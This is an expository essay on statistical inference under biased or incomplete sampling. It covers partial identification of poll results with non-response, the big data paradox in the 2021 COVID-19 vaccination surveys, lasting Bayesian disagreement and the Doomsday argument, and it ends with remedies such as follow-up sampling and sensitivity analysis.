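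A suspicion about the sampling weakens the evidence only to the extent that it made that evidence probable. The dealer's filter greatly weakens the evidence from ten good items because it gave that result a probability of 1, and any sample with a bad item a probability of zero. Suppose the buyer instead has a vague suspicion, also with a prior of 10%, that someone fixed the number of good items, with every number from zero to ten equally likely. Ten good items then have a probability of only 1/11 under that suspicion, and the likelihood ratio for the 90% batch is 32, compared with 4.1 for the filter. The vague suspicion weakens the evidence less because it spreads its probability across every possible result.

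The buyer also must not choose a suspicion about the sampling to fit the result. Noor and Yang show that someone who changes the rival process, or the weight given to it, from one piece of information to the next may accept trades that are certain to lose money. A rival account can include a dealer who adapts to his customers, as long as it specifies how he adapts.

This standard is hard to meet, because people often think of a filter only after seeing a suspiciously perfect sample. A buyer who does this can try to give the filter the probability she would have given it beforehand, but she can hardly be sure that the result has not influenced her. It is better to find a test for which the two explanations predict different results. The filter affects only the items the dealer chooses, so the buyer can pick ten more from the batch at random herself. If all ten are good, they favour the 90%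 batch by the full 357 to 1, however little she trusts the dealer.

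## When more data cannot settle how the sample was drawn

The buyer could avoid relying on the dealer by drawing items from the batch herself. But often nobody can draw a better sample, and collecting more data in the same way leaves the same doubt. Suppose a polling firm asks a random sample of adults a yes-or-no question. Half reply, and 80% of those who reply say yes. What share of all adults would say yes?

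Out of every 100 people the firm asked, 40 said yes, 10 said no and 50 didn't reply. If all 50 would have said no, the true share of yes answers is 40%. If all 50 would have said yes, it is 90%. The replies are consistent with any share in that range, even if the firm asks a million people instead of a thousand, because half of the new people won't reply either.

### What unlimited data would determine

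A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised this idea in 1949, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. It separates two reasons for being uncertain. Sampling error comes from having seen too few cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem would remain even if the sample were infinite. In the poll, the share of yes answers among people who reply is identified, but the share among all adults is not. If *u* is the share of non-repliers who would say yes, then

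population share = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × *u*

and the replies contain no information about *u*. The range is always as wide as the share of people who don't reply. Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1989, and economists now call a quantity *partially identified* if the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes such bounds as sharp, which means that no valid method could get a narrower range from the same data without further assumptions.

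Most researchers add an assumption, such as that the answers are missing at random. Non-repliers would then resemble repliers, and the population share would be 80%. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which examines poverty in Australia, calls a version of this assumption implausible for voluntary surveys, though survey designers routinely build it into their weights. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

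The opposite complaint is that the bounds are too cautious. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954 but later decided that it gave errors too large to be useful. The lower bound of 40% is reached only if every non-replier would say no, which is hard to believe about most questions. But the answers collected can't justify that judgment, because it is about people who didn't answer.

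### A prior that never washes out

A Bayesian can express that judgment as a prior for *u*. The table shows the best estimate of the population share under three priors, each of which stays the same whatever the repliers answer.

| Belief about the people who didn't reply | Estimate of the population share |
| --- | --- |
| 80% would say yes | 80% |
| Every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 65% |
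| 20% would say yes | 50% |

These estimates are the same after a thousand replies as after a million. The probability of the replies depends only on how many people reply and what those people think, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of *u* is exactly 1.

The same thing happens in any model with an unidentified part. If the data bear only on the identified quantities, then

P(identified, unidentified | data) = P(identified | data) × P(unidentified | identified)

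As data accumulate, the first factor converges on the truth, but the second, which is part of the prior, never changes. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces this result to work by Dale Poirier in 1998 and proves a more general version, in which the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the range the data allow. One of his examples involves rounding. If a form records ages in completed years and the recorded average settles at 40, the true average is somewhere between 40 and 41. A Bayesian's estimate within that range depends on the prior, however many forms come in.

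Data can still change beliefs about an unidentified quantity if the prior ties it to an identified one, as Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Someone might believe that non-repliers are always ten points less likely to say yes than repliers. If 80% of replies are yes, this person concludes that *u* is 70% and the population share is 75%. The replies change the estimate, but they can't test the assumed ten-point gap.

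### Two people who never agree

Bayesians often defend personal priors by arguing that enough shared evidence will make the priors irrelevant. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that a person who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it from informative data, so two such people should end up agreeing. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can fail if people are even slightly unsure how the data relate to the truth.

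Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a drug works, and read an endless series of published trials, each positive or negative. In the usual argument, they know that 70% of published trials are positive if the drug works and 30% if it doesn't. The share of positive trials will settle at 70% or 30%, and both will learn whether the drug works.

This argument needs each long-run share to be possible under only one of the two hypotheses. If Ann and Ben aren't certain how journals select trials, they may give at least a little probability to every share under both hypotheses. Then no share rules either hypothesis out, and each reader's odds approach

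limiting odds = prior odds × *f*(ρ | drug works) / *f*(ρ | drug doesn't work)

where ρ is the long-run share of positive trials and *f* is the probability density that the reader gave to that share beforehand. Once ρ is known, more trials can't change the ratio of densities, and Ann's ratio may differ from Ben's.

In a numerical version of their example, Ann starts with a probability of 1/3 that the drug works and Ben with 2/3. Ann is 99% sure that published trials give the correct result 70% of the time, give or take one percentage point. Ben is 99% sure that the figure is 75%, with the same margin. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the trials are uninformative, in which case every share of positive results is equally likely, whether or not the drug works.

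| Long-run share of positive trials | Ann's final probability that the drug works | Ben's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% | 99.96% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% | 99.99% |

If the share of positive trials settles at 70%, Ann thinks the trials are informative and becomes nearly certain that the drug works. Ben had expected 75% or 25%, so he concludes that the trials are uninformative and returns to his prior. Yet both expect 70% of future trials to be positive. Before reading anything, each was about 99% sure of learning the truth and just as sure that the other would not.

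The usual model avoids this disagreement by assuming that Ann is certain of the 70% and 30% figures. If she then saw 600 positive trials out of 1,000, she would, oddly, favour "the drug works" by more than 10⁷³ to 1, even though 600 is nearly seven standard deviations below what she expects from a drug that works. She would attribute the gap to chance and never question her figures, however many trials she read. Acemoglu and colleagues reasonably find this unappealing.

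A run of good results can be suspiciously long, as the dealer's was, so their alternative can reasonably allow a positive trial to count against the drug. In their example, a university president hears that a journal prints only exceptional work, but would start to doubt that claim if a candidate for promotion had 2,000 articles there.

They prove only that, for every standard model, *some* vanishingly small uncertainty produces lasting disagreement; other kinds may not. In one standard family of examples, agreement survives if the probability of a deviation from the expected share falls exponentially or faster as the deviation grows, as it does under a normal distribution, but fails if the probability falls only like a power of the deviation. They also show that when the uncertainty is small enough, the two readers' beliefs stay close for a long time before separating again, so Ann and Ben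 might agree for as long as anybody runs trials.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

In early 2021, three online surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses given, so statisticians could compare the surveys with the true figures, which is rarely possible. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues made this comparison for first doses among adults.

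| Survey | Answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 points. The errors of both large surveys grew from month to month, so the trend was wrong too.

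Adjusting for known differences between the sample and the population helped less than one might hope. The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and didn't weight its answers by education, so it underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census survey did weight by education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Ipsos answers using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. Ipsos's recruitment method seems to have mattered more than its weighting.

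A small sample doesn't guarantee quality. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures and found that 29 differed significantly, most of them too high. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that an Indian survey with about 25,000 answers a week had an average error of 37%, while one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%.

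### Quality, quantity and difficulty

Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had already worked out how such errors arise. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that the error of a sample average is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

The first term, ρ, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The middle term measures the quantity of data, where *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. It measures how difficult the problem is, since a population in which everyone agrees is easy to survey. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer truthfully.

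For the Facebook survey, with 250,000 answers from a population of about 255 million adults, the middle term is about 32 and σ is about 0.5, so an error of 17 points requires a ρ of only about 0.01. When so few people answer, even large differences in who answers produce small correlations. For the survey to show 70% instead of 53%, vaccinated adults had to be about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to end up in the sample. A random draw from a population of size N would typically keep ρ near 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 here.

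Bradley and colleagues also calculated an *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would typically have an error as large as the survey's. For the Facebook survey, it was below 10 in April 2021. When the true share is near 50%, the typical error of a random sample of nine people is 0.5/√9, or about 17 percentage points.

The usual margin of error leaves out ρ and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to about 0.2 points with 250,000 answers. The selection error doesn't shrink, so a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the same wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox. He estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. With a ρ of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A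 comment in the blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that this isn't a real paradox and that the error bars should count the total error, not just sampling error.

Getting the total error right is the hard part, because nobody can estimate ρ from the sample. Everyone in the sample answered, so it has no non-respondents to compare them with. Meng points out that if we could estimate ρ from the sample, we could calculate the error and subtract it. This is the same problem as the silent half of the poll, with ρ in place of *u*.

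### One draw from all of humanity

An official count eventually exposed the selection in the surveys, but the *Doomsday argument* relies on an account of sampling that nobody can check. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie proposed the argument in the 1980s. Its conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you give the smaller total a probability of 5%, based on what you know about wars, asteroids and so on. Now assume that you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If there will be N of them, your chance of being the 100 billionth, or of having any other particular birth rank, is 1/N. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion:

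(1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000

Prior odds of 5 to 95 become odds of about 53 to 1, a 98% probability that half of all the humans who will ever live have already been born. The mathematics is the size principle from word learning, applied to a single example. The result depends on the 1/N likelihood, which comes entirely from the assumption of a random draw.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of the doomsday argument in 1993 that seems to need no prior. Only 1% of people are among the first 1% to be born, so we can be 99% confident that we are not, and that the total will be below 10 trillion. But this confidence matches a Bayesian answer only for certain priors, such as one in which the probability of each total N is proportional to 1/N. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) objects that if we know nothing about our birth rank or N, we shouldn't be able to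 predict anything.

Defenders say that we have no reason to think we were born unusually early. According to *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), finding ourselves among the first 1% of humans should surprise us as much as finding that our haemoglobin level is in the lowest 1%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general rule, the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, under which each of us should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, explains it with urns. If one urn holds ten numbered balls and another a million, and a ball drawn from one of them is numbered 7, it probably came from the urn with ten.

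The obvious objection is that nobody selected us at random, the way somebody drew the ball. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, regards the assumption of a uniform draw as the argument's conceptual flaw. Leslie answered the objection by imagining that three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one, even though no lottery assigned you to a century. If everyone with an emerald bets this way, 5,000 people win and three lose.

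All 5,003 people in Leslie's example certainly exist, whereas in the Doomsday argument it is uncertain whether the later people will ever exist. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, of which 50 end at 200 billion people and 950 go on to 200 trillion. Each planet has exactly one person with your birth rank, and only 50 of those 1,000 people live on a planet that ends early, so each of them should put the probability of an early end at 5%. A defender of the Doomsday argument can reply that there is only one humanity, so there are no other planets to count.

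*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* reaches the same 5% by a different argument. If 200 trillion people will live, there are 1,000 times as many chances for you to exist as there would be with 200 billion. The *Self-Indication Assumption*, a rule that treats your existence as evidence, therefore favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, which exactly cancels the effect of your rank. Ćirković argues that the reasons given for this rule are flawed or inconclusive. Awkwardly, the rule also favours any theory that implies more observers, before anyone has looked for other evidence.

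The answer also depends on the reference class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that it could easily change by a factor of ten depending on who counts as one of us, for example whether our descendants still count once they have computers in their brains. The paper also applies the same argument to the past. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to kill everyone, we would know roughly how many people would be born after us. This should then change our estimate of how many people had lived before us, which seems absurd.

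Leslie's emerald example shows that it can be sensible to reason as if from a random draw when no draw took place, but not that it is sensible here. No observation could settle whether it is, because everyone we can examine was born early enough to be examined now. A shift from 5% to 98% is a lot to rest on an assumption we can't test.

### What narrows the range

For the poll, the most direct remedy is to survey a random subsample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose the firm visits 100 of them at home and all 100 answer, 30 of them saying yes. The estimated population share is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Even a million more ordinary replies could not narrow the range this way. If only 60 of the 100 answer and 18 of those say yes, the range is 49% to 69% before allowing for sampling error, which is still much narrower than 40% to 90%.

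An outside benchmark, such as the CDC's count, shows the error on the question it covers. Since June 2021, one American survey panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination figures. Whether this also corrects other answers depends on whether the same people are missing for the same reasons. Bradley and colleagues warn that a survey that is wrong about vaccination can't be assumed to represent the population on anything else, unless the researchers can give a separate reason to trust it. Meng suggests using the values of ρ from past elections as a prior for the next one, which assumes that voters' willingness to answer hasn't changed much.

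Knowing why answers are missing can help even without a benchmark. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies a survey of HIV in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away, reasons that the analysis treats as unrelated to HIV. Suppose that in the poll, 20 of the 50 missing replies were lost in the post and the other 30 people refused. Whether a letter gets lost doesn't depend on the answer inside, so the firm can set those 20 people aside. Of the remaining 80, at least 40 and at most 70 would say yes, so the range narrows to between 50% and 87.5%.

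Comparing groups can narrow the range of possible rates further. In an example of Manski's, the data on three doctors put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50–60%. The assumption would be false if sicker patients went to better doctors. A polling firm can make the assumption true, for example by offering randomly chosen groups different payments for replying.

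When none of this is possible, researchers can report how the answer changes under different assumptions about how the data were sampled. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the poll, suppose people who would say yes are *k* times as likely to reply as people who would say no. The odds of yes among the replies are 4 to 1, so the odds in the population are 4/*k* to 1.

| *k* | Population share |
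| --- | --- |
| 0.44 | 90% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 40% |

The two ends of the table are Manski's bounds. The table shows that most adults would say yes unless *k* is at least 4. In the Facebook survey, the corresponding figure was about 2. That doesn't prove anything about a different question, but it gives the reader more to judge by than the 80% alone.

Someone who has to act on a range can still choose sensibly. Manski favours the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight. If a clinic must order doses for the adults who would say yes, and each dose too many is as bad as each dose too few, it should order for 65% of adults, the middle of the range from 40% to 90%.

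Only the sensitivity analysis is possible for the Doomsday argument, because nobody can randomly sample people who haven't been born. With the same prior, the probability of the smaller total number of humans is 98% if you are a random draw from all humans who will ever live, and 5% if you are one from the people alive today.
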